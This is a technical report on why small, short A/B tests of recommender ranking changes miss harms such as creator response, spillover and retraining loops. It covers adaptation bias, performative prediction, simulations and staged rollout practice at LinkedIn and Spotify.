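# Staged testing and release of recommender systems to detect harms that appear only at scale

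## How ranking changes are tested and what small tests miss

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. Social media feeds, video apps, online shops and music services all use one because each has more material than anyone could look through. Companies change these systems constantly. They usually test a change on a small share of users first, compare those users with others who don't have it, and raise the share in stages if nothing looks wrong. This method catches many faults, but it has trouble detecting harms that take millions of people, or many months, to develop.

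### From candidates to a ranked feed

Most large recommender systems follow the steps described in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022): candidate generation picks a wide set of items that might suit the user, ranking scores each one, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep it varied. Candidate generation has to be fast but can be crude. *Recommended Selves* (2026), following an earlier account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, describes a cut from potentially millions of items to about 500. By contrast, on a Chinese short-video platform that Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, the first step cuts billions of videos to several million, and the user's phone finally receives the 10 to 20 with the highest scores.

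The score comes from predictions. For each candidate, a model estimates how long this user would watch and how likely the user is to like, share or comment, going by what the user and similar people did before. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, most of them engineers at the video company Kuaishou, write it like this:

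score = α₁ × prediction₁ + α₂ × prediction₂ + … + α_M × prediction_M

Here M is the number of kinds of feedback, and each α is the weight on one of them. X describes the score in its "For You" feed in much the same way, as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, in code that it released in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The weights are a business decision, and platforms revisit it often. When X was still Twitter and first published its formula, it had already updated the file once by the time of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

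A ranking change is any change to the model, the objective or the rules that decide which items a user sees and in what order. A new weight is one of the simplest examples.

The actions that these systems predict are collectively called engagement. *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), which Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence wrote for the British communications regulator Ofcom, defines engagement as behaviour that arises in normal use of a platform and that supposedly correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Optimising for engagement means choosing the predictions and weights so that the feed draws as much of this behaviour as possible. Luo and colleagues' platform has a commercial motive to do this, because its income from advertisements, sales commissions and a cut of the gifts that viewers send to live-streamers depends on how much people use the app. But engagement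 may not reflect value to the user, because people also click on, share and reply to things that upset them.

### A platform with 500 million users

The discussion from here on uses an invented platform with 500 million users. The platform decides to give predicted comments more weight in its ranking because it thinks people who talk to one another get more out of the service than people who scroll without interacting.

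Suppose a platform scores each post by adding the predicted chances that a user will like it and comment on it, each multiplied by a weight. A certain user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a post that insults the local football team, the chances are 6% and 3%. With both weights at 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the insult 0.09, so the photo comes first. If the platform raises the comment weight to 3, the photo scores 0.13 and the insult 0.15, so the insult comes first, even though nobody at the platform set out to promote insults.

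### The A/B test

The platform would run an A/B test to learn what the new weight does. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes the common form, in which a computer randomly assigns each user to a treatment group, which gets the new algorithm, or a control group, which keeps the old one. The treatment share is the percentage of all users who get the ranking change at a given moment. Our platform might start at 1%, or 5 million people, and compare them with 5 million of the other users. A ramp is the planned series of stages by which the share then rises towards 100%.

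Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything that came before the test, including things nobody thought to measure. Luo and colleagues checked this on 100,000 users from each group. In the week before the platform changed anything, average app use was 0.989 standard deviations in one group and 0.990 in the other. If such similar groups later diverge, the ranking change is the natural explanation. The usual estimate of its effect is the difference in means, which is the average outcome in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

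With millions of users, this estimate is very precise. Suppose 1% of users report a post to the moderators in a given week. With 5 million people in each group, the two groups' rates would typically differ by about 0.006 percentage points through chance alone, so a rise from 1% to 1.02% would stand out. Large platforms watch dozens or hundreds of such measures at once, according to *Evaluating recommender systems*, and when one crosses a preset threshold, a person may have to review the change. A guardrail metric is a measure that a ranking change must not worsen beyond a set limit, however much the change increases engagement.

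### What a launch decision needs to know

The test precisely compares two groups on a platform where 99% of people still have the old ranking, but the company is deciding whether to give everyone the new one. Li and colleagues call the difference between giving an algorithm to all users and giving it to none the "global treatment effect", and a company needs to know this effect to choose which algorithm to deploy. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, add that the system must have had time to adjust. This report uses "full-release effect" for the difference between a world where everyone gets the ranking change and one where nobody does, after both have settled.

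The difference in means is a fair estimate of the full-release effect if each user's outcome depends only on that user's own assignment. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It is breached by interference, where one unit's outcome depends on whether other units get the change. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) stresses a less obvious part of the assumption, that there must be no "hidden treatments". An algorithm that retrains during the test on data from both groups breaks this condition, because it is no longer the algorithm that would exist if everybody, or nobody, had the change.

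A larger sample does not remove this bias. If the platform had 5 billion users and tested the change on 1% of them, the estimate would be more precise but just as far from the effect of a full release.

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, are mostly concerned with improvements that tests miss. They describe a thumbnail redesign that showed no significant effect in tests before each of its two launches but a consistent improvement afterwards, perhaps because creators had by then made better thumbnails for the new format. They give no figures, so the case is more an illustration of the problem than proof of it. Creators could also adapt to a ranking change in ways that harm users, and tests before launch could miss that too. The next section covers Zheng and Zhao's formula for the gap between test and launch results.

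### Five kinds of harm that a small, short test can miss

- Producer response: creators, publishers or political parties change what they post because ranking rewards something new, in our example whatever makes people comment.
- Spillover between users: one person's feed affects another person, as when someone with the new ranking leaves angry replies that people with the old ranking then read.
- Retraining loops: a ranking model learns from behaviour that earlier rankings helped to cause, so that users who answered provocative posts because the feed was full of them get more of the same.
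- Slow accumulation: an effect too slight to notice in any one week, on sleep or on trust in other people, adds up over months.
- Rare or concentrated harm: a few people suffer badly while the average hardly moves.

A small test misses some of these harms because they occur only when many people are on the new ranking. It misses others because detecting them takes many people or a long time, even though they are present from the first day at any treatment share.

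### Harms that need scale in order to exist

Producer response is the clearest example of what small tests miss. Take a creator who gets 100,000 views a day. At a treatment share of 1%, about 1,000 of those views come from people with the new comment weight. If that weight doubles how often they see the creator's most provocative posts, the daily total rises to 101,000, an increase no creator would notice among ordinary daily changes. At full release, the same posts would bring twice the audience. During the small test, the creator has no reason to change anything, so the harm has not yet occurred and better statistics could not detect it.

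Creators are likely to respond once they can tell that comments count for more in the ranking. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier findings that some creators believe algorithms favour provocative material and adapt their work accordingly, that creators ask viewers for replies to raise the comment count, and that some suspect even toxic comments help. Chen and colleagues note that creators on the short-video app Kwai cannot see a viewer's watch time but can see likes and comments, which make them more likely to post again. Giving comments more weight therefore raises the importance of a signal that creators watch. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) cites a complaint about this kind of response, in which BuzzFeed's chief executive said that Facebook's 2018 feed update boosted divisive content.

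Hron and colleagues argue that A/B tests are poor at measuring effects on producers for two reasons. Producers are hard to split into separate treatment groups because the same creators serve users on both sides of the test, and content often changes only some time after deployment. The delay is visible in a three-week platform experiment in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024). The number of popular creators active each day was 0.2% lower in the first week, 0.24% higher in the second and 0.48% higher in the third. A one-week test would have shown a decrease and missed the later increase, which was still growing in the third week.

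Spillover between users also depends on how many of them have the new ranking. In a test on 1% of users, someone with 200 friends has on average two friends in the treatment group, whichever group they are in themselves, so both groups read nearly the same comment threads. A self-reinforcing quarrel requires several people whose feeds all push them towards it, and the chance that any given pair of friends both have the new ranking is one in 10,000. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers of this kind, between connected people, from competitive ones, where one party's gain reduces a rival's share, and notes that Facebook reported both in its experiments on content ranking.

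Small tests can miss the effects of retraining loops, but only partly because they are small. When one model serves everybody, a 1% group supplies roughly 1% of its training data and can hardly influence it. Anything the model learns from that group also affects the control group, so comparing the two groups' means does not capture the shared effect. Brennan and colleagues found signs of such leakage in a test on a recommender system with millions of users. The treatment, assigned by country and covering 25%, boosted recently published items. In control countries whose viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries, users also watched more recent items, though their algorithm had no such boost. The evidence is a correlation across countries, and the researchers do not call it fully rigorous, but it is in the direction expected from shared training data.

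A loop can also form around a single user, which requires hardly any scale. Luo and colleagues tested a campaign meant to get people to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Each treated user got at most one boosted video, in a feed of roughly 400 a day. Use during those hours rose by 14.75% in the campaign week, and eight weeks after the campaign it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. The researchers think that users' reactions led the system to show them more celebrity and related entertainment, which it had previously shown too little of. They infer this from which categories grew in the feed afterwards. They did not run a version of the experiment with the learning switched off, so some lasting change in the users themselves remains possible.

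### Harms that need scale, or time, in order to be seen

The sleep campaign also shows how a short test can miss slow effects. A test that ended with the campaign would have caught the rise in night-time use but missed that it lasted for two months. A harm that builds up in this way can be just as real for 5 million people as for 500 million. Adding more users to a short test does not help, because the test still ends too soon.

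Larger tests do help detect rare harm. Suppose that the new comment weight doubles the share of users who suffer a severe harassment campaign in a given week, from one in a million to two. A test with 5 million people in each group would then find about ten cases under the new ranking and five in the control group. Even if the ranking had no effect, chance would put ten or more of the fifteen cases in the new-ranking group about 15% of the time. With half the platform, or 250 million people, on each version, the counts would be about 500 and 250, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the test would also have caused about 250 more people to suffer severe harassment campaigns that week.

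Even a test of that size can miss concentrated harm if the platform measures only averages. YouTube's "violative view rate" is the percentage of all views that go to videos which break its rules. *Evaluating recommender systems* notes that the rate does not measure severity, and that child sexual abuse material might barely affect the rate because few users circulate such material. To detect this kind of harm, the platform needs a separate measure for the worst-affected users or the worst material, and it has to choose that measure before it knows where the harm will occur.

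No single kind of evidence covers all five harms. Models and simulations come first because they can represent a full release before anyone attempts one, although they rely on assumptions about how people will behave. Controlled experiments come next, starting with ramps and the estimates drawn from their stages, followed by tests that randomise whole groups, producers, regions or periods, comparisons that run for months or years, and field experiments on attitudes and wellbeing. The remaining parts cover the records of past releases, the legal and regulatory findings, and the release plan that the evidence supports.

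## Models and simulations of partial release

Zheng and Zhao give a short formula for how much the effect measured in a test on a small share of users can differ from the effect of full release. They call this error algorithm adaptation bias.

### The gap between the test and the full release

Take any outcome that the platform can average over users, such as minutes spent in the app or hostile posts seen. Let N(s) be its average among people with the new ranking when the treatment share is s, and O(s) its average among people with the old ranking at the same moment. The test measures

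test result = N(s) − O(s)

but the company wants to know

full-release effect = N(100%) − O(0%)

The full-release effect compares two settled platforms, but during the test both groups share one platform, which has adjusted to a mixture of the two rankings. The bias is the test result minus the full-release effect, and regrouping the terms gives

bias = [N(s) − N(100%)] − [O(s) − O(0%)]

The bracket with N is the adaptation gap for the new ranking, which is how far its users are during the test from where they would be after a full release. The bracket with O is the adaptation gap for the old ranking, which is how far the test has moved the control group from where it would be if nobody had the change. This is only a rearrangement, so it holds for any platform and outcome, but it does not determine how large either gap is.

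In a small test the control group hardly moves, so nearly all the bias comes from the new ranking's gap. Zheng and Zhao expect the bias to be negative in most cases, which means that tests favour the ranking already in use. They give five reasons why a new ranking may do worse in a test than after launch:

- A niche or new item may need a large audience to catch on, and the test group is too small to provide one.
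- A multiplayer game or a social feed may need more people on the new version at once than the test supplies.
- Training data come mostly from users of the old ranking, so the new model gets little feedback on the items it would promote. (Tests that randomise groups, discussed later, can reduce this problem.)
- Creators change their style, format or upload times only once a new ranking signal visibly affects their audience.
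- Payments and other rewards may still favour whatever did well under the old ranking.

Zheng and Zhao support this with two kinds of field case. One is the thumbnail redesign described earlier. They suggest that, besides the thumbnails being better, items that suited the new format drew more engagement, so the system showed them more often. The other is closer to our comment weight. When engineers changed terms in the ranking objective, or weights in the loss function that a model minimises during training, the gains were small in tests before launch and consistently larger in analyses afterwards.

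Zheng and Zhao's report of larger gains after launch is interesting because effects usually shrink after launch. Companies launch the changes that tested well, and some of those tested well by luck. But Zheng and Zhao give no figures for the ranking changes and explain little about how they measured the gains after launch, which a busy season or another product change could also have increased.

### The same algebra with a harmful outcome

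The formula can be used for harmful outcomes as well as good ones, and all five of Zheng and Zhao's reasons apply to harms too. A rumour, for instance, also needs a large audience to catch on.

Suppose 10% of the posts people view on our invented platform are hostile. The platform raises the comment weight in stages and waits at each stage until creators have responded.

| Treatment share | Hostile posts per 100 views, new ranking | Hostile posts per 100 views, old ranking | Test result | Bias |
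|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | – | – |
| 5% | 11 | 10 | +1 | −11 |
| 50% | 16 | 14 | +2 | −10 |
| 100% | 22 | – | – | – |

Full release raises the number of hostile posts per 100 views from 10 to 22, an increase of 12. When 5% of users have the new ranking, they see existing hostile posts slightly more often, and creators don't notice. At 50%, half of every creator's audience has a feed that rewards provocation, so creators produce more of it. Their new posts also reach people with the old ranking, who now see 14 hostile posts per 100 views instead of 10. The test then shows a difference of 2 when the true effect is 12, because most of the harm has reached the control group too.

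At 50%, the new ranking's gap is 16 − 22 = −6 and the old ranking's gap is 14 − 10 = +4, so the formula gives a bias of −6 − 4 = −10. Going from 5% to 50% brought the treatment group five points closer to its state after full release, but it also moved the control group four points away from its starting state. The estimate therefore improved by only one point, even though the treatment share was ten times as large. If the platform had a guardrail metric that allowed up to three extra hostile posts per 100 views, the change would pass at both stages, but the increase at full release would be four times the limit.

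The platform could notice that its control group's mean has risen from 10 to 14. Randomisation does not help to explain the rise, because both groups experienced the same events over those weeks, and one of them, such as an election, might have caused it. In the extreme case, where a harm reaches both groups equally, the difference in means is zero at every treatment share.

The error can also make a change look better than it is. If the platform measured satisfaction, and hostile posts gradually lowered it, people in the treatment group would be more satisfied during a small test than after the release, so the first bracket would be positive.

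### Performative prediction

In this example, a model that predicts comments ends up changing who comments and on what. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. In one of its examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applies the idea to recommendations. If a model predicts that someone will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, and the person becomes more likely to watch it. The theory also covers people who deliberately change their behavior in response to a model. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), mentions customers who change their finances to game a credit model, much as creators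 might write to attract comments.

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that the world produces once that model is in use. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about:

performative risk(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

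Companies typically deal with shifting data by retraining, fitting a new model to the data that arose under the last one. If this process settles, it ends at a performatively stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast.

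The coin example also applies to clicks. Suppose 60% of viewers would click on a provocative post if the model predicted 50%, and each additional point in the prediction raises the real rate by 0.3 points, because the platform promotes posts with high predictions. (For calm posts, the rates are the same distance below 50%.) A model that predicts 60% causes a real rate of 63%. Retrained on that result, it predicts 63% and causes 63.9%. After a few more rounds, the model is stable, and it correctly predicts a rate of about 64.3%. The optimal model predicts 75% and causes a rate of 67.5%. Its prediction is off by 7.5 points, but its average squared error is lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it makes people's behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict.

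A settled retraining loop is therefore no evidence that the platform is in a good state. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data a platform collects while using a stable model never contradict the model. A ranking model that has led people to click on provocative content, and then correctly predicts that they will, passes every accuracy check. Low performative risk doesn't show that the platform is in a good state either, because it measures how well the model predicts people's behavior, not their well-being.

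Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split performative risk into learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ its possible successor, then

performative risk(θ) = risk of θ on D(φ) + [risk of θ on D(θ) − risk of θ on D(φ)]

Learning means lowering the risk on D(φ) by fitting people as they behave under the current model. Steering means changing their behaviour so that the new model's risk falls, and the bracketed term measures this effect. A test on 1% of users estimates the learning part fairly well, because the platform's data still come almost entirely from D(φ), but it misses any steering that works through creators or other users. The bracketed term closely resembles Zheng and Zhao's adaptation gap for the new ranking, with prediction error in place of hostile posts.

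In the theory, retraining is sure to settle if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to a change in the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the click example this factor is 0.3, so the distance falls from 4.3 points to 1.3 and then to 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining may never settle if the response is too strong or the loss lacks the required curvature. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, which large platforms use for ranking, because their losses do not generally have this curvature.

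The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what was deployed before. It therefore cannot represent a harm that outlasts its cause, such as moderate creators who quit during a hostile year and never return, although later extensions let earlier deployments affect the data. A platform can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ.

### Simulated retraining and simulated creators

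A simulation gets around this by assuming how people would respond to each ranking.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, used this approach to test whether attempts to give less popular items a fairer chance still work after repeated retraining. They started with four datasets of real ratings, covering films, music and consumer products, and compared eight recommendation algorithms with a baseline that always recommends the most popular items. In each of 50 rounds, the system retrained and gave every user a list of 30 items. The user picked one at random and rated it, usually close to 4 out of 5, and the rating was added to the data for the next round. They also re-ranked the lists in two ways. One method reserves room for less popular items, and the other matches the popularity of the list to the user's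 own history.

Without re-ranking, nearly all the algorithms concentrated attention on fewer items over successive rounds. On the product-review data, 8,485 users each added one rating per round to a catalogue of 8,462 items, so random recommendations would have raised the average item's rating count by about one per round. The popularity of the items the algorithms recommended grew much faster. On the larger film dataset, re-ranking reduced this popularity bias throughout the 50 rounds, but only at strengths of 0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sparser product data, it often had little effect even at those strengths.

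These results show that the interventions can keep working when the recommender is repeatedly retrained. It is less clear whether they would work with real users, because Holzleitner and colleagues did not compare their 50 rounds with any platform's history. Their simulated users never ignore the list or prefer one item on it to another, and they cannot leave. The catalogue is also fixed, so the model has no creators who might respond to the extra attention. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies users' choices and that real feedback loops may be stronger or weaker.

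Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, proposes a pre-deployment audit that models content creators as players in a game. Each creator chooses what kind of item to make, aiming only to get as much exposure as possible from a given recommender, and the audit looks for outcomes where no creator could gain exposure by slightly changing their content. Using film and music ratings to represent the audience, Krauth found that creators clustered on broadly appealing content when the recommender explored more, by showing items other than its top choices. Recommendation models that described users and items in more detail rewarded content that suited men's tastes better than women's, and this gap was wider after creators adapted than before.

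This method could find a problem like our 22 hostile posts without a live test, because it calculates where creators would end up rather than where they are now. But real creators also care about money, reputation and what they enjoy making, and they do not know the ranking formula. Some versions of the game have no stable outcome, so the audit cannot predict what creators would do in those versions.

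### Social networks of language-model users

Researchers can use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to simulate people who read, write and answer posts. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 simulated users, whose ages, politics and interests came from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could write about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Each user's feed held ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from elsewhere.

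The simulated network developed three familiar problems: users mostly followed their own party, a small elite received most of the attention, and more partisan users had slightly more influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies, each in a stronger form than a company would probably adopt. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51 (0 means everyone has equally many followers, and a value near 1 means a few users have almost all of them). But it also strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

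A platform can use side effects like these to decide which guardrail metrics to add before a live test, but they are much weaker as forecasts. Larooij and Törnberg checked that the unaltered network showed patterns known from real platforms and that two other language models produced similar patterns, but not whether any of the six remedies had the same effect on real people. The link between partisanship and influence was also weak to begin with, with correlations of about 0.1, and each condition had only five runs.

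In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared an effect with a human experiment. They showed 13,835 users simulated by language models 20 successive feeds, each with 40 real posts from X. Some users got two or four extra news posts per feed, others got two posts under a celebrity's name, and others got two posts near the top. News engagement (likes, comments, reposts and follows) was 0.027 actions per feed in the control group. It rose to 0.227 with two extra posts, 0.363 with four, 0.347 with celebrity names and 1.618 with posts near the top.

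Li, Wertz and colleagues compared their simulation with a field experiment on YouTube that had increased the share of news in people's recommendations. They divided the rise in the news share of users' activity by the rise in the news share of the feed. This ratio was 1.36 for the human viewers, and 1.33 and 1.11 for the simulated users with two and four extra posts. The ratios are close, given that one study measured videos watched and the other measured actions such as likes. But the comparison covers only the extra posts. The largest effect came from moving news to the top, and there is no human result to compare it with. Li, Wertz and colleagues warn that the size of this effect may partly reflect how language models process long texts. In the control group, the first three posts received 70% of all engagement.

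More importantly for a release decision, this simulation has no personalisation or feedback loops. It estimates how users react to a different feed while everything else stays fixed, which an ordinary A/B test already measures well. The same limit applies to a more ambitious check in *AlignUSER* (2026) and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which both compare simulated users with the results of 55 past A/B tests on a food platform. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* prevents hindsight by giving its simulated users only information from before each test. Even a simulator that matched all 55 results would only predict test results, including their adaptation bias. In our example, it would correctly predict the test result of +2 at a treatment share of 50%.

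### How far to trust the simulated users

Few simulations have been checked even this much. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulations with language-model agents and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable. Researchers simulating social media often compared the style of the simulated posts with that of real ones. Larooij and Törnberg point out that style is mostly irrelevant to testing a ranking algorithm, which depends on when and how users react to one another.

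Small choices in a simulation's set-up can also affect its results more than the factor under study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of simulated players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Describing the same personality in a bullet list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with one language model and by about 1 point with another. In a simulated social network, showing users ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of interactions between users with the same opinion from 54.2% to 56.8%, a small but statistically significant shift. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about platform interventions need the strictest audits, because readers may take them for predictions.

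Simulated users based on language models have known errors that can hide harm. Developers train most of these models to be polite and helpful, which biases a simulation against finding hostility. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), simulated discussions often drift towards consensus where real platforms have conflict, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the models have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes simulations that match the human average but have too little variation or too few minority opinions, so they could easily miss a harm that falls on a few people. Not every error makes the simulated platform look safer. For example, the review by Larooij and Törnberg mentions simulated users who followed the crowd more than humans do, in the same software that Li, Wertz and colleagues later used.

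### Why a simulation cannot clear a release

A simulation can show that a harm is possible. Suppose that, under a range of plausible assumptions, creators who want exposure, a retraining loop and the new comment weight together produce 22 hostile posts per 100 views. The platform then has a specific mechanism to look for and a reason to measure what creators post as well as what users see. Simulations can also rule out the weakest designs early. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) recommends using its language-model tests as a screening stage, so that only the designs that pass go on to live experiments.

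The platform can also use the simulation to check its test plan, because the full-release effect there is known exactly. Engineers could run their planned 5% and 50% tests in the simulation and see whether the estimates come close to the known effect of +12. If the plan yields +2, it needs changing, regardless of how realistic the simulated users are.

A simulation result of no harm is much weaker evidence than a result of harm. Suppose the engineers build a simulation in which creators never change what they post. The new ranking then picks out existing hostile posts slightly more often, the count stays near 11 even at full release, and the change looks almost harmless. More runs or more simulated users would not correct this, because the engineers have assumed that creators don't respond. A perfect match with the platform's existing records would not correct it either, because those records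 come from a time when creators had no reason to respond to the new weight.

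## Raising exposure in stages

A platform eventually has to try a ranking change on real users, whatever its simulations predict. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), whose title stands for speed, quality and risk, describes LinkedIn's approach. LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year, and the average experiment went through four stages of about six days each. Staff chose the stages themselves and used more than 300 different sequences in 2015 alone. They kept changes at 5% of users for about as long as at 50%, which Xu and colleagues considered inefficient because the two stages have different purposes.

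### The phases of a ramp

LinkedIn's framework has four phases:

1. Small stages, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, limit the damage if something is wrong. Staff should move on as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for a statistically significant result.
2. A 50% stage, lasting at least a week, measures the effect.
3. Optional stages above 50%, usually of a day or less, check that the servers can handle the load.
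4. An optional holdout keeps a small group, such as 5% of users, on the old version, usually for over a month.

The 50% stage gives the most precise estimate because the estimate is a difference between two averages, and a small group's average is noisy. If a share q of users has the new ranking and everyone else is in the control group, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

1 / [q × (1 − q)]

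The typical error is smallest when the treatment share, q, is 50%. It is five times as large when q is 1%, and 1.7 times as large when q is 10%.

Running a small stage for longer is a poor substitute for raising exposure, since mostly the same people come back and behave much as they did before. For almost all of LinkedIn's metrics, one week at 10% gave a more precise result than two weeks at 5%. A longer test at a small stage can also lose more revenue. In a hypothetical example from Xu and colleagues, a change lowers revenue by 1%. Testing it for two weeks at 10% would lose as much as 1.4 days at full release, and the test would still be too imprecise to detect the loss. A two-day test at 50% would detect it and lose only as much as one day at full release.

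### How the algorithm decides to ramp up

LinkedIn automated the early stages with a measure of risk for each metric. In simplified form, the risk of moving to a treatment share q is

risk(q) = |δ| × r × q

Here δ is the relative difference between the treatment and control groups so far, and r is the share of users whom the change affects. The algorithm sets a minimum for r and q so that a severe effect on a few people still counts. The formula ignores the sign of δ because an apparent improvement can turn out to be harmful. The people responsible for a metric decide how much risk to tolerate.

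Each day, the algorithm tests whether the risk is tolerable at each possible share, and moves to the largest share that passes. If even the smallest share is too risky, the ramp stops. If the data are inconclusive, the algorithm waits, but if they are still inconclusive after seven days, it recommends moving up anyway. LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of wrongly passing an excessive risk, but only up to a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a tolerable one, because it had other systems for catching bad experiments quickly. The algorithm monitors over 100 metrics and needs to find tolerable risk on only 80% of them, provided that it finds excessive risk on none.

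Xu and colleagues replayed the algorithm on 484 past experiments. The algorithm moved 71% of them to the 50% stage in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. At a 5% stage, it recommended moving up after one day in 58% of cases, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those recommendations. But Xu and colleagues used data from each experiment's 50% stage to imitate the smaller stages, so they had to assume that a change has the same effect at every treatment share.

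The risk formula depends on the same assumption. In the earlier example, users with the new comment weight saw 11 hostile posts per 100 views at the 5% stage, against 10 in the control group, so δ is 10%. The formula predicts that moving to 50% will raise the number of hostile posts seen across the platform by 5%. At 50%, however, the two groups would see 16 and 14, an average of 15, which is a rise of 50%.

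### Recent practice

LinkedIn's figures are old, but large platforms still release changes in stages. According to Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?*, over 300 teams at the company run more than 10,000 experiments a year across 750 million users. Spotify's *What is a Phased Rollout?*, updated in July 2026, gives two typical ramps. A small wording change might go from 5% to 50% to 100% in three days. A major redesign might take two weeks and six stages (1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%).

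Spotify also separates testing an idea from releasing it. Ankargren explains in *Experiment like Spotify* that the company first runs an ordinary A/B test on a fixed share of users to see whether the idea works. It then raises the share in a rollout, while staff watch only guardrail metrics.

Short stages make sense if problems appear quickly. Spotify's *What is a Progressive Rollout?* states that most do, since slow performance, crashes and broken features tend to show up within hours. That is plausible for software faults but not for creators' responses, which were still growing in the third week of the experiment described earlier.

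Other companies also decide quickly. Meta's tests usually last 14 days, and its researchers are trying to shorten them. In *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), a team tested a new ranking policy for an online shop from 15 to 22 March and began the full rollout on 24 March. The test metrics listed in the paper cover sales, orders, advertising and clicks.

Staged testing stops many changes. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, attributes the rollbacks to guardrail metrics, but the 42% seems to include changes that simply failed to make the intended improvement. The article also advertises Spotify's testing software. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that in the two divisions that run most of the company's experiments, only about 12% of experiments found an improvement. Neither figure can include harms that the tests missed.

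### What the 50% stage leaves open

Xu and colleagues write that after the 50% stage "there should be no additional concerns regarding end user impact". This assumption fails for four of the five harms described earlier.

Producer response, spillover between users and retraining loops can all grow as exposure rises from 50% to 100%. At 50% they already affect the control group, which hides part of the harm. The assumption also fails for harms that accumulate slowly, because a week is too short to see them. Xu and colleagues recommend a holdout when users may react differently over time, but they treat it as an exception.

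The fifth harm, rare or concentrated harm, fits the assumption better. At the 50% stage, our platform has 250 million people in each group, so a comparison between users provides as much information as it can. The platform still has to measure the harm and look beyond averages.

### Evidence of no harm

A guardrail metric can show no harm because there is none or because the test is too small to detect it. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses two different tests to address this.

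A deterioration test checks for evidence that the metric has become worse. In a non-inferiority test, the platform assumes that the change makes the metric worse by more than a set margin, and releases the change only if the data rule this out.

Suppose our platform tolerates at most 3 extra hostile posts per 100 views. In a small test, the estimated increase is 1, with a margin of error of 4 in either direction. The change passes a deterioration test because the true effect could be zero, but fails a non-inferiority test because it could be as high as 5. In a larger test, the estimate is still 1, but the margin of error is 0.5. The change now passes the non-inferiority test because the effect is at most 1.5, but fails the deterioration test because the effect is at least 0.5.

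Spotify recommends a change only if at least one target metric improves, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no metric shows a significant deterioration, and the experiment passes quality checks. One check compares group sizes with the planned split, since a mismatch suggests a fault in the assignment or the data.

Non-inferiority tests need a lot of data when there are many guardrails. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, ten independent tests will all pass it only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With ten guardrails and one target metric, Schultzberg and colleagues' correction restores the overall chance to at least 80% by giving each test a 98% chance of success, which requires a little over twice as many users. A platform might be tempted to drop guardrails or widen their margins instead.

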